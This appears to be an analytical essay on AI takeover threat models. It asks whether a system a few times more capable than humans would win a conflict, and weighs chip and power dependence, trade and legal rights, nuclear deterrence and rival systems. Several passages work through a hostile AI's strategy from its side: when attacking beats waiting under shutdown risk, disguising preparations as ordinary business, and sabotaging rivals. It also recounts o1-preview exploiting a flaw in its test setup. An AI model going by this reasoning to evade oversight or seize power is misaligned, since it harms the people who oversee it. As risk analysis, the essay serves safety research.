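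An AI in conflict with people would need to answer conditional questions, such as how a particular action would change a government's chances of survival. These are harder than questions about whether the government will fall. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think AI is still worse at these questions than the top superforecasters. They are preparing an experiment that should measure this better within a few months.

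## If people could not win, would it matter how far ahead the system was?

Suppose none of these limits protects people, and a system five times as capable as the smartest human would win an open conflict with them 99% of the time. A system a thousand times as capable could then hardly do better, unlike the chess engines that kept improving their results in games played with a handicap.

The chance that levels off, though, is the system's chance of winning a conflict that has already started. People also care whether one starts, how long they have before it does, and what they would have left afterwards. The chance of losing everything is the chance that the system attacks multiplied by the chance that it wins if it does. In an invented example, a five-fold system has a 30% chance of attacking and a thousand-fold system has a 90% chance. Either would almost certainly win, so the risk to people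 would be about 30% with the first and 90% with the second. Whether real figures would differ so much depends largely on what the system would lose by attacking.

### Winning without surviving

Yudkowsky has written that losing to a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. A blog post from AI Impacts replies that the AI would not win either if that happened. Data centres need electricity, and people run the power stations and make the spare parts. The specialised chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with a few key firms at each stage and much of the knowledge in their engineers' heads. If chips lasted six years and their ages were evenly spread, half would have failed three years after production stopped, assuming the electricity lasted that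 long.

A system with long-term aims would have to consider whether it could keep itself running after beating people. Suppose it has a 99% chance of winning but only a 20% chance of keeping itself running afterwards. Attacking would then achieve the system's aims about 20% of the time. A system a thousand times more capable than the smartest human could hardly improve on the 99%, but it might raise the 20% to 90% by working out how to run the power stations and factories without human help.

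Perhaps the five-fold system could work that out too. AI Impacts answers that the system couldn't be confident without testing its skills in practice. Robots with hands as good as ours wouldn't be enough, since most people can't make a computer chip with theirs. The system might instead persuade or force the engineers to work for it, but it would need a great many people in many countries to cooperate. The argument also doesn't cover a system that doesn't mind destroying itself, although a system without long-term aims would have less reason to seek power.

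A reader of the post complained that it overstates the difficulties because it never considers the AI's side. That seems fair. A system could stockpile chips, run fewer copies of itself, or spare only the workers it needed. If ten million people could keep its power stations and factories going, its dependence on people would protect about one person in 800. The true number would be larger, because those workers would need farmers and doctors, but it might still fall far short of everyone.

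Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) proposes a milestone that marks the end of this protection: a population of AIs that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. In January she thought it was plausibly five to ten years away. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, written with Timothy B. Lee, Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. They discuss the shortcomings of humanoid robots, the knowledge that nobody has written down, and the profit motive. The profit motive may matter most for a hostile system, because companies that wanted cheaper labour would build the robots without the system having to do anything suspicious.

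### Trading with someone better at everything

Even a self-sufficient system might gain more from trading with people than from destroying them. The reason is *comparative advantage*, a principle economists credit to David Ricardo. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky gives the example of two imaginary countries, one of which is better at making everything.

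| | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both gain because making a hotdog takes Freedonia as long as making 2.25 buns, but takes Sylvania only as long as making 1.5. At any exchange rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog, each country works less to get its imports than it would to make them itself.

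If Freedonia became a thousand times as fast at making both products, trade would still help it, but the same swap would save it 3.6 seconds instead of an hour. Comparative advantage can persist however large the gap is, but the stronger side has less reason to trade as the gap grows.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein expect the reverse, that a more capable AI would generally gain more from trade. They give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. Doing her taxes would take her half an hour and cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she saves $200 by paying Betty $300 to do them. If Alice becomes ten times as productive at law, doing her own taxes would cost her $5,000, and hiring Betty saves her $4,700. But if she also becomes ten times as fast at taxes, the job would take her three minutes and cost her $500 again,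 so hiring Betty saves her only $200. The gains from trade therefore grow if an AI improves mainly at the work it values most, but if it improves equally at everything, they stay the same size and become a shrinking share of what it has.

People don't trade with ants, as skeptics often point out, but Grace (2023) argues in *We Don't Trade With Ants* that this is because we can't talk to them, not because they have nothing to offer. She estimates that a colony of a million ants would work for about $5 of sugar a day. Based on how fast meat ants strip a carcass, they could clear about 70 grams of crumbs, enough for the floor of a small cafeteria, and they would be even more useful inside pipes or on the outside of skyscrapers. If they agreed to leave our houses, we wouldn't have to kill them. AI systems can talk to us, so this obstacle wouldn't keep them from trading with us.

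Grace admits that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, since ants can do many things that we can't. She doesn't discuss the disadvantage that communication lets a system threaten people as well as make them offers, whereas we can't threaten an ant into cleaning a floor.

### Labour and land

Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic of comparative advantage but points out that it assumes both parties go on existing. Comparative advantage didn't save horses from the glue factory when cars arrived, because a horse's work was no longer always worth the cost of its hay. It also didn't guarantee that Europeans would leave Native Americans their land, since the land could be worth more to the Europeans than trade with its owners.

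His main example is sunlight. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, so a superintelligence that enclosed the Sun to collect its energy would give up only that fraction by leaving a gap for us. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French businessman, is $77. Arnault wouldn't give a stranger $77 just because he could afford it, and he wouldn't pay $77 for a cookie he could buy more cheaply elsewhere. Similarly, to buy their sunlight, people would have to use it to produce more of what the superintelligence valued than it could produce with the same sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

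Whether a system would gain more from trading with people or from seizing their resources depends on the size of the capability gap. Suppose that people's work is worth 10 units a year to the system, after it has paid them, and that it could make 8 units a year from their land and energy. The system would then do better to trade, even if it could seize everything at no cost. If a far more capable system could make 800 units from the same land and energy, while people's work was still worth 10, only the cost of attacking people would protect them.

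How people fare would also depend on what the system is short of. People need energy to live but don't need AI chips. According to Salib and Goldstein, a system short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for something more valuable. A system short of energy would do better to take over the power supply and let people starve. They suggest that a more capable system might build fusion reactors, end its energy shortage and have a reason to employ people again. That is possible, but such a system would probably also be better at making robots to do the maintenance.

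### Making peace the better choice

Salib and Goldstein think the law now pushes people and AI towards conflict. An AI belongs to its developer, which can delete it or retrain it at will. A system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth less to the owner than a replacement that shares 80%, so the owner has good reason to get rid of the system, and the system has good reason to resist. They model this as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

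| | System attacks | System leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | people 5,000, system 0 |
| People leave the system alone | people 0, system 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Their remedy is to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Contracts make trade reliable, and property rights and the right to sue stop people from taking back what the systems have earned. They would not give systems a right to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve themselves, because these rights could quickly upset the balance of power. If each round of trade earns both sides 3 points, then after 1,667 rounds each has more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking. Each side then does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, but still does best by attacking if it expects an attack.

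The model leaves out the possibility that trade will end. Salib and Goldstein remark that discounting future gains would in general just mean that more rounds are needed, but if the risk of trade ending is high enough, no number of rounds is enough. If trade has a probability h of stopping after each round, the expected total is 3/h, which exceeds 5,000 only if h is below 0.06%, or about 20% a year with one round a day. On these payoffs, a system that thought its risk of being shut down was higher than that would do better to attack. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the threat of replacement matters so much.

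The amount a war would destroy matters too. In another of their examples, two equally strong sides would destroy 20% of all resources by fighting, so each can expect 40% from a war and should prefer any agreement that gives it more. The same method works for unequal sides. The last two columns of the table assume, for illustration, that war with a five-fold system would also destroy 20% of all resources and that a thousand-fold system would win with almost no damage.

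| | Equal sides | Five-fold system | Thousand-fold system |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's chance of winning | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| Resources that war destroys | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| System's expected share from war | 40% | 79.2% | 99.0% |
| Most that people could keep by agreement | 60% | 20.8% | 1.0% |

Between the last two columns, people's chance of winning falls by less than one percentage point, but the most they could keep falls from about a fifth of everything to a hundredth. Almost all of that loss comes from the drop in destruction, which saturation doesn't cover. People might get much less than this maximum. According to Econlib, an economics website, comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain from trade but not how they will divide the gains. A system with a 99% chance of winning would be in a strong position to demand nearly all of them.

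Salib and Goldstein call a system "high-power" if it could reliably overpower humanity, and think that legal rights would make no difference to it. But the system they describe as having no reason to keep the peace could make devastating weapons at trivial cost and use them too quickly for people to destroy anything it valued. A less powerful system that would very probably win, but would suffer losses, might still prefer peace. People could increase those losses, for example by preparing to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AI far more than it would hurt them. Even a shutdown mechanism that only sometimes worked would help.

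There is evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But no group of people has ever been a thousand times as capable as another, so we can learn little from such results about how large a gap in capability can be before trade stops discouraging violence. Giving AI systems rights could also make things worse, because a system that spent its earnings on weapons or research might become powerful enough that it no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein would forbid such spending and require systems to record how they use their computing power, but people would have to enforce those rules against a system they could not defeat.

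### Time to notice

A system that needed factories and robots before it could do without people would take longer to prepare, and some of its preparations would be hard to hide. AI Impacts observes that it is much easier to find out whether an AI is making chips or running its own electricity grid than whether it is lying about its aims. Suppose people have a 5% chance each month of noticing what a system is doing and stopping it before open conflict begins. Their overall chance of stopping it would be 10% if it needed two months to prepare and 71% if it needed two years.

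But the extra months add little if people keep misreading the signs, as OpenAI's staff did for weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Preparations might also look innocent. A new chip factory full of robots would alarm nobody if a company had ordered it and expected to profit.

Extra time helps only if people use it. The interviewer Wilbin, introducing a conversation with Cotra recorded in October 2025, noted that AI companies planned to have their AI systems work on alignment and security once AI was rapidly improving itself. None had promised how much of this work they would do, and he thought the pressure to keep up with competitors might be irresistible. In that case, a slower takeover might only give the companies more time to compete.

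The size of the gap also matters for safeguards, since supervision that works across a small gap in ability may fail across a large one.

### A system that waits

A defender of saturation can accept all of this and answer that a five-fold system would only take a few years longer than a thousand-fold one to reach the same result. A five-fold system that foresaw the consequences of attacking too early could behave well, earn money and help companies automate their factories, then act once it no longer needed anyone. If small advantages compound as quickly as *How smart could a superintelligence get?* suggests, it might not have to wait long.

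Whether waiting is a good strategy for the system depends on how much it would gain and on the risk that it will be shut down or overtaken in the meantime. Suppose that an attack today has a 20% chance of success, because the system still needs people, and that in ten years the chance will be 90%. If the risk of being shut down or overtaken is 5% a year, the system has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, so waiting gives it a 54% chance of success. If the risk is 20% a year, it has only an 11% chance of lasting that long, and its chance of success falls below 10%. It should wait if the annual risk is below about 14%, and otherwise act sooner or give up the idea.

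Current AI systems would easily fail that test, because developers routinely replace old versions with new ones. A system would also have reason to hurry if a rival might act first. Salib and Goldstein add that if whoever strikes first has the advantage, neither side can safely wait too long, though delay is useful for planning while that advantage lasts. Replacement would matter less to a system that expected its successors to share its aims, since they could carry out the plan instead.

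A system that risks deletion if it waits may attack while it still depends on people, and both sides could lose everything. Legal rights would make such an attack less likely by removing the threat of deletion, but they would also let a hostile system wait safely. People could not easily tell a system that was content to trade from one that was waiting for a better chance to attack.

The defence also depends on what the system gains later, rather than on the several-fold lead it began with, because the system waits ten years while its resources grow and robots take over human work. In those years, people could also strengthen their defences, develop better tools or learn how to give AI systems safer aims. The result would be the same only if none of this made a difference.

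### What the system wants

Yudkowsky says that Arnault, who has $170 billion, could certainly spend $77 on a particular cookie "if he wanted to", but that whether he would depends almost entirely on his wanting to and very little on his wealth. The same applies to whether a superintelligence would keep people alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A superintelligence could easily spare that much energy, but it would have no reason to unless it cared about people.

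Yudkowsky expects developers to replace any system with modest aims, one that would take what it needed and leave the rest. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would call it a failure and build another. He thinks training on hard problems produces persistence, and cites a security test of OpenAI's o1-preview. The program it was supposed to attack had failed to start, so o1-preview found a flaw in the test setup, started a new copy of the program and had it print the answer. This shows a system going to some lengths to finish a task. It is much weaker evidence that such a system would want everything it could take, and a persistent system could also care what happens to people.

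A larger lead can help people or harm them. A system that wants people to do well can protect them better if it is a thousand times as capable, while sacrificing less of its other aims. If the system is indifferent to people, the same lead means it no longer needs their labour or faces danger in fighting them, and these may have been its only reasons for leaving them alone.

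## Could a rival's later gains still change the outcome?

While a leading system gathers resources or deals with people, other companies and states will keep improving their own systems. Under step 4 of the argument, pre-emption, these later gains would not change the outcome, because the first side past the several-fold threshold could stop everyone else from catching up.

To block a rival's later gains, the leader would need a large enough lead and enough time to use it. It would also have to be willing to act against its rivals, and they would have to be unable to deter it with the threat of retaliation. Some likely leaders would not meet all of these conditions. For example, a company that was years ahead would commit a serious crime if it sabotaged its competitors' data centres, and its own government might stop it.

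### How large are the leads?

Suppose that ability doubles every four months. This is only an assumption, but it is close to Google DeepMind's estimate of how fast effective computing power doubles. A leader L months ahead of its rival is then 2^(L/4) times as capable. A fivefold gap requires a lead of about nine months. A 200-fold gap, like the one between the January and July systems in the earlier example, requires about two and a half years.

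Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines an AI system's results from many tests into one score. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. The table converts some of the leads on this index into ratios, using the four-month doubling time.

| Lead | Length | Ratio of ability | Source |
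|---|---|---|---|
| Median stay of a model at the top since GPT-4 | 7 weeks | 1.3 | The Decoder |
| Closed models over open-weight ones, average since January 2026 | 4 months | 2 | Epoch AI |
| American models over Chinese ones, average since 2023 | 7 months | 3.4 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4's stay at the top | about a year | 8 | Epoch AI |
| American models over Chinese ones, longest since 2023 | 14 months | 11 | Epoch AI |

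Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the files needed to run them. The typical leads are all smaller than fivefold, but some of the figures probably understate the real leads. The seven-week figure measures how long an individual model stays at the top, so a model's stay ends even when its own company replaces it. A company could also keep its best system private for months.

Four months may be too low for the open-weight models as well. They were 8 points behind on average, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, although the private results may exaggerate it if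 outside companies ran the open models badly. In computer security, which would matter most for sabotaging a rival, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months, or about threefold.

Even a small lead could be valuable against a rival with similar resources. Under the contest formula, a twofold lead gives the leader a 97% chance of winning if decisiveness is 5, and 80% if it is 2. A seven-week lead gives about 80% and 64%, respectively. The leader doesn't face the enormous handicap an AI would face against humanity, but these odds are still a poor basis for an attack that could provoke a war.

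### How a small lead could become a large one

If both sides keep doubling their ability every four months, a twofold lead stays twofold, even as the difference between them grows. The leader might go from 2 units to 200 while its rival goes from 1 to 100, which widens the difference from 1 unit to 100.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" that predicts a different result. Its supporters expect that once AI systems do most AI research, progress will compound so quickly that even a small lead becomes insurmountable. But compounding increases the ratio of the leader's capability to a rival's only if each doubling takes less time than the last.

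Suppose the leader's AI takes over its research and makes progress ten times as fast. When a rival four months behind reaches the same stage, the leader will have made 40 months of progress at the old pace. That is ten doublings, so the leader's AI will be about a thousand times as capable as the rival's. In the same way, a seven-week lead would become a 16-fold gap.

But the rival is still only four months behind. If nobody stops it, its research speeds up too, and it reaches the leader's current level in four months. If the leader meanwhile hits a limit, the gap closes. Acceleration therefore makes the leader far superior for a short time, and whether the leader can pre-empt the rival depends on what it can do in that time.

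The Hugging Face attack took days, so four months might be plenty for sabotage by computer. Building an army of robots would probably take longer. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) points out that almost seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first atomic bomb. Wu adds that a rival needs only enough power to resist the leader's plan to dominate, which usually takes less time to acquire than the power to match it.

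### Will AI research accelerate?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one that AI systems can produce without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or the computing power used for training. This might not happen even if AI did all the research, because although better AI speeds up research, each further improvement becomes harder to find. The paper notes that some writers have assumed that AI doing all the research would be enough.

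In the next table, AI does all the research, and every doubling of its ability doubles the speed of the work. The first doubling takes four months, and the rival starts four months after the leader. The rows differ in how much more work each doubling takes than the one before.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Leader's time to become about 1,000 times as capable | Leader's ability as a multiple of its rival's at that point |
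|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 25% less | 15 months | 59 |
| twice as much | the same | 40 months | 2 |
| 2.5 times as much | 25% more | 11 years | 1.09 |

A modest difference in how quickly ideas become harder to find decides whether a four-month lead turns into a 59-fold gap or almost disappears.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that AI progress could accelerate in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Better algorithms have recently made AI about three times as efficient each year. Aschenbrenner thinks that AIs doing this research could achieve a decade of such gains, a factor of 100,000, in a year or less. He expects the computers available then to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading laboratory now.

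He accepts that this wouldn't make progress a million times as fast, mainly because experiments need computing power, and adding researchers doesn't add any. But his argument only requires progress to be ten times as fast. His colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most useful experiments could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. AI researchers could also test more ideas on small models, and every gain in efficiency would let them run more experiments.

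The best objection Aschenbrenner has heard comes from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, but they contribute little to progress at the leading laboratories. If more researchers helped as much as Aschenbrenner expects, one would expect these academics to have contributed more. They may contribute little because they have much less computing power than the laboratories, but that would mean computing power is a serious bottleneck.

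In the AI Futures Project's model, ideas for experiments become harder to find while AI gets better at *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without more computing power. In some of the group's simulations, AI goes from matching the best human researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, progress stops accelerating until more computing power is available. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gives a 30% chance that superintelligence will follow within a year of AI that can replace a project's whole coding staff, and a 60% chance that it will follow within three years. A four-month lead over a rival would equal a third of a one-year transition but only a ninth of a three-year one.

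The philosopher David Thorstad is much more sceptical. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and progress continued only because companies spent vastly more on it.

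The last example counts against a model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which an AI's intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. The model assumes that constant effort kept computers improving at their historical rate, and Thorstad says this assumption is false. He also warns against assuming that growth will keep accelerating because it has done so in the past. A well-known 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

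Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is less damaging to Aschenbrenner than it looks. If nine-tenths of a process can become almost instantaneous and the rest can't speed up, the whole process becomes about ten times as fast, which is all Aschenbrenner needs. But if only half of the process can speed up, the whole becomes at most twice as fast.

Thorstad also allows that diminishing returns may not prevent research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He is arguing against machines many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, so a system a few times more capable than the smartest human could be possible even if he is right. Slow growth after that point would make it hard for the leader to get far ahead. It would also keep any rival from becoming a thousand times as capable for a long time, so rivals' later gains would threaten the leader less.

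The evidence so far doesn't show a continuing acceleration. According to Epoch AI, the top score on the Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, a change that roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. The score has increased at a steady rate since September 2024. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace. These figures come from a period when people still did much of the research, so they are weak evidence about what will happen when AI does nearly all of it.

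Amadori and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction, in a pitch to investors, that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." That could still come true, since the later cycles have only begun, but the early evidence is against it because the top place typically lasts seven weeks.

### A threshold or a slope

Pre-emption would be easier to believe if reaching some particular level of AI capability gave the owner a decisive advantage over everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that such a level exists. They suggest that, on an imagined scale of capability, a side at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one only slightly behind.

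Suppose each level gives a 60% chance of beating the level below, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and that the odds multiply. A side 12 levels ahead then has a 99% chance of winning, and a side 15 levels ahead has a 99.8% chance, even though a single level only raises an even chance to 60%.

Suppose that people stay at level 1, apart from any help they get from tools, while the leading AI rises from level 13 to level 30 and a rival AI stays three levels behind it. The leader has at least a 99% chance against people throughout, so saturation holds. But the rival's chance against the leader stays at 23%, because the rival improves as fast as the leader does.

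The rival might also catch up suddenly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a competitor's model, and theft. AI companies generally reach only level 2 or 3 on a commonly used five-level security scale, where level 5 protects against the most determined operations of powerful states. Getting to level 4 or 5 would take more than a few months of quick fixes. A state that stole a model's files would have the leader's system at once, whether that system was twice or a thousand times as capable as the state's own. The state would still need the chips to run the system and people who could improve it. A leader with a very capable AI might also use it to improve security before anyone stole it.

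Military strength depends on equipment too. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, studied how earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity affected armed forces. They think a state is unlikely to turn a lead in AI into military dominance quickly. A better drone design matters little until factories have built large numbers of the drones.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set two conditions for a superintelligence to give the first state that builds it a decisive military advantage. It must cause an extremely rapid or sudden leap in military power, since other states could keep up with a gradual increase. It must also undermine those states' existing deterrents, above all their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

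### What nuclear weapons suggest

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For the four years in between, only the United States had atomic weapons. Some prominent Americans, including von Neumann, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. The American government never attacked, and it didn't manage to end the Soviet programme by other means.

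The United States had few bombs at first, the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe, and few Americans wanted another war so soon. A large lead lasting years was not enough without the will to use it and confidence that this would work. An AI might hesitate less. Wu summarises Bostrom's argument that confusion, uncertainty and coordination problems restrain human organisations from seizing power, but would restrain an AI less. Such an AI could still decide that an attack was too risky.

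In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued that a lead in bombs would lose its value once both sides had enough of them. If 2,000 bombs could destroy either country's economy, it would matter little that one side had 2,000 and the other 6,000. The damage a country can suffer has an upper limit, much as a probability does.

In Brodie's example, saturation protects the weaker side because it can already do unacceptable damage, so the stronger side can't safely use its extra bombs. The saturation in the argument about AI instead leaves the weaker side almost certain to lose. Even so, a leading AI that was sure to win a war might be unable to fight one safely if its rival could destroy what the leading AI valued before losing.

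Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thinks the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb was arguably as important as the invention of the atomic bomb, and he expects the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to be similar. Seven years after Hiroshima, the hydrogen bomb multiplied the power of a single weapon about a thousandfold. This increased the destruction a war could cause, but it didn't give the United States lasting control over the Soviet Union, which soon had hydrogen bombs as well.

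### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence would bring victory even over a nuclear power. Amadori and colleagues quote his suggestion that better sensors and targeting could improve missile defences, and that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. They also list cyberattacks that might leave an opponent completely unable to retaliate.

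An attacker would need to stop nearly every warhead. Suppose the other side has 300 warheads, and the attacker wants at least a 90% chance that none gets through. If each warhead's fate is independent, the attacker needs at least a 99.965% chance of stopping each one, which means missing no more than about one in 2,850. If it stopped 99%, three would still get through on average. Katzke and Futerman think the United States would not risk losing even one major city in a war with China, although it might win that war.

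Warheads may not fail independently, however. A flaw in the system that sends launch orders could disable hundreds at once, and a very capable AI might excel at finding such flaws. The other side could respond with backup systems that don't use computers, or with standing orders for what to do if contact is lost. An attacker couldn't fully test its plan beforehand, so it might be too unsure to act even if the plan would work.

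Capability well beyond a few times the smartest human's could therefore matter a great deal for deterrence. An AI would have to be able to stop practically all of a rival's warheads, not just 99% of them, before it could disregard the threat of retaliation. It would also need time to build the interceptors, and rivals could see the factories going up. Deterrence might work poorly against an AI that didn't care about cities, but it would presumably care about the data centres and power stations that kept it running.

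### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a strong reason to act before that happens. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can race towards superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its adversaries don't understand the stakes, don't know about the project, or believe they can win the race themselves. They think a project of the required scale is unlikely to stay secret. If an adversary thinks it can win, the leader's advantage must be small. So the leader most likely to be attacked is one that is clearly about to gain lasting control.

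Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a proposal on this danger in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They accept that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others, as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain, states would deter one another from building it through *mutual assured AI malfunction*. A state whose project came too close could expect covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and possibly missile strikes on its data centres. If every major state believed this, none would try to build superintelligence.

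Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas this threat has to stop a project before it succeeds. States would therefore have to notice in time that a rival was close, and roughly agree on what "close" meant. OpenAI took almost ten weeks to understand what its own agents were doing, so a foreign intelligence service might easily miss a sudden improvement. It might also mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one, and that mistake could start a war.

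Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage could stop progress permanently. Better algorithms and chips let developers do more with smaller computers, and developers could spread the work across many sites. In time, nobody would need a large data centre to build AI more capable than the threats had allowed. The policy might still delay progress by several years, and the slower pace would give rivals a better chance of keeping up.

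Sabotage could also help the leader. If the means of wrecking a data centre were cheap and reliable, the leader could use them against followers, as step 4 supposes, or followers could use them against the leader first. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) considers nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer security and nine that defenders do, and finds no single answer to which side AI will help. For example, attackers choose the time and target and need only one success, but defenders control their own networks and can recover from damage. A leader will find it hard to shut rivals out if defenders have the advantage, and may be destroyed before it can try if attackers do.

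### When there are several AI systems

In 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which is roughly that whatever strategy a hostile AI uses to gain influence over the long-term future, people with similar resources could copy it and gain a similar amount. If this holds, no AI would gain an advantage just by being ruthless. The name comes from game theory, where one can sometimes prove that a player has no winning strategy because the opponent could use it first.

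Suppose people and the AI systems working for them control 99% of the world's resources, while a hostile AI controls 1%. If the hostile AI doubles its money every year by investing it, people can do the same, and the shares stay at 99% and 1%. Christiano listed several ways this could fail. For instance, people may be unable to build capable systems that really serve them. People also need food and clean air, so a hostile AI could threaten them in ways that would not work against it.

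The assumption also fails if one side is so much more capable that the other can't copy its strategies, so a rival's later gains could matter. In the earlier example, the January system doubled its resources every month and had 64 times its original resources after six months. Suppose the July system starts with the same resources the January system started with but, being more capable, doubles them every two weeks. It gains one doubling a month on the January system and catches up after another six months. The January system keeps its lead only if it uses those months to stop the July system, or has already taken something the July system needs to grow, such as the supply of chips.

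A later, stronger system that served people's interests could find the first system's hidden copies, repair the networks it had broken into, or defend the people resisting it. A self-interested system might also protect people if their survival hurt its rival. Wu suggests that an AI might prevent another from exterminating humanity because extermination would benefit the other AI more than itself. That protection would last only while the rivalry did, and the protector might have its own reasons to exploit people.

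The rival system could also displace the first and treat people no better. The pre-emption claim would then be false, because the rival's later gains had decided which system ruled, but people would still have lost. A state that cared only about human survival would therefore have little reason to keep a second project going unless the second system might treat people better than the first.

The two systems might instead make a deal, as Good half-jokingly expected of American and Russian machines. If the newcomer had a 90% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources, fighting would get it 72% of the resources on average and the older system 8%. A deal would let them also share the 20% that the war would have destroyed. People would get part of that 20% only if they had something to bargain with or at least one of the systems cared about them. Systems that can inspect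 each other's code might find it easier to trust each other than to trust people, though inspection could also expose their weaknesses.

Whether a stronger, friendly system could rescue people depends on when it arrives. If the first system had taken over governments and factories but left people alive, a friendly system built a year later might still restore their control. But no later gain in capability could bring people back if the first system had killed everyone within the first month. Even a system that would eventually lose power to its rivals could do something permanent before then.
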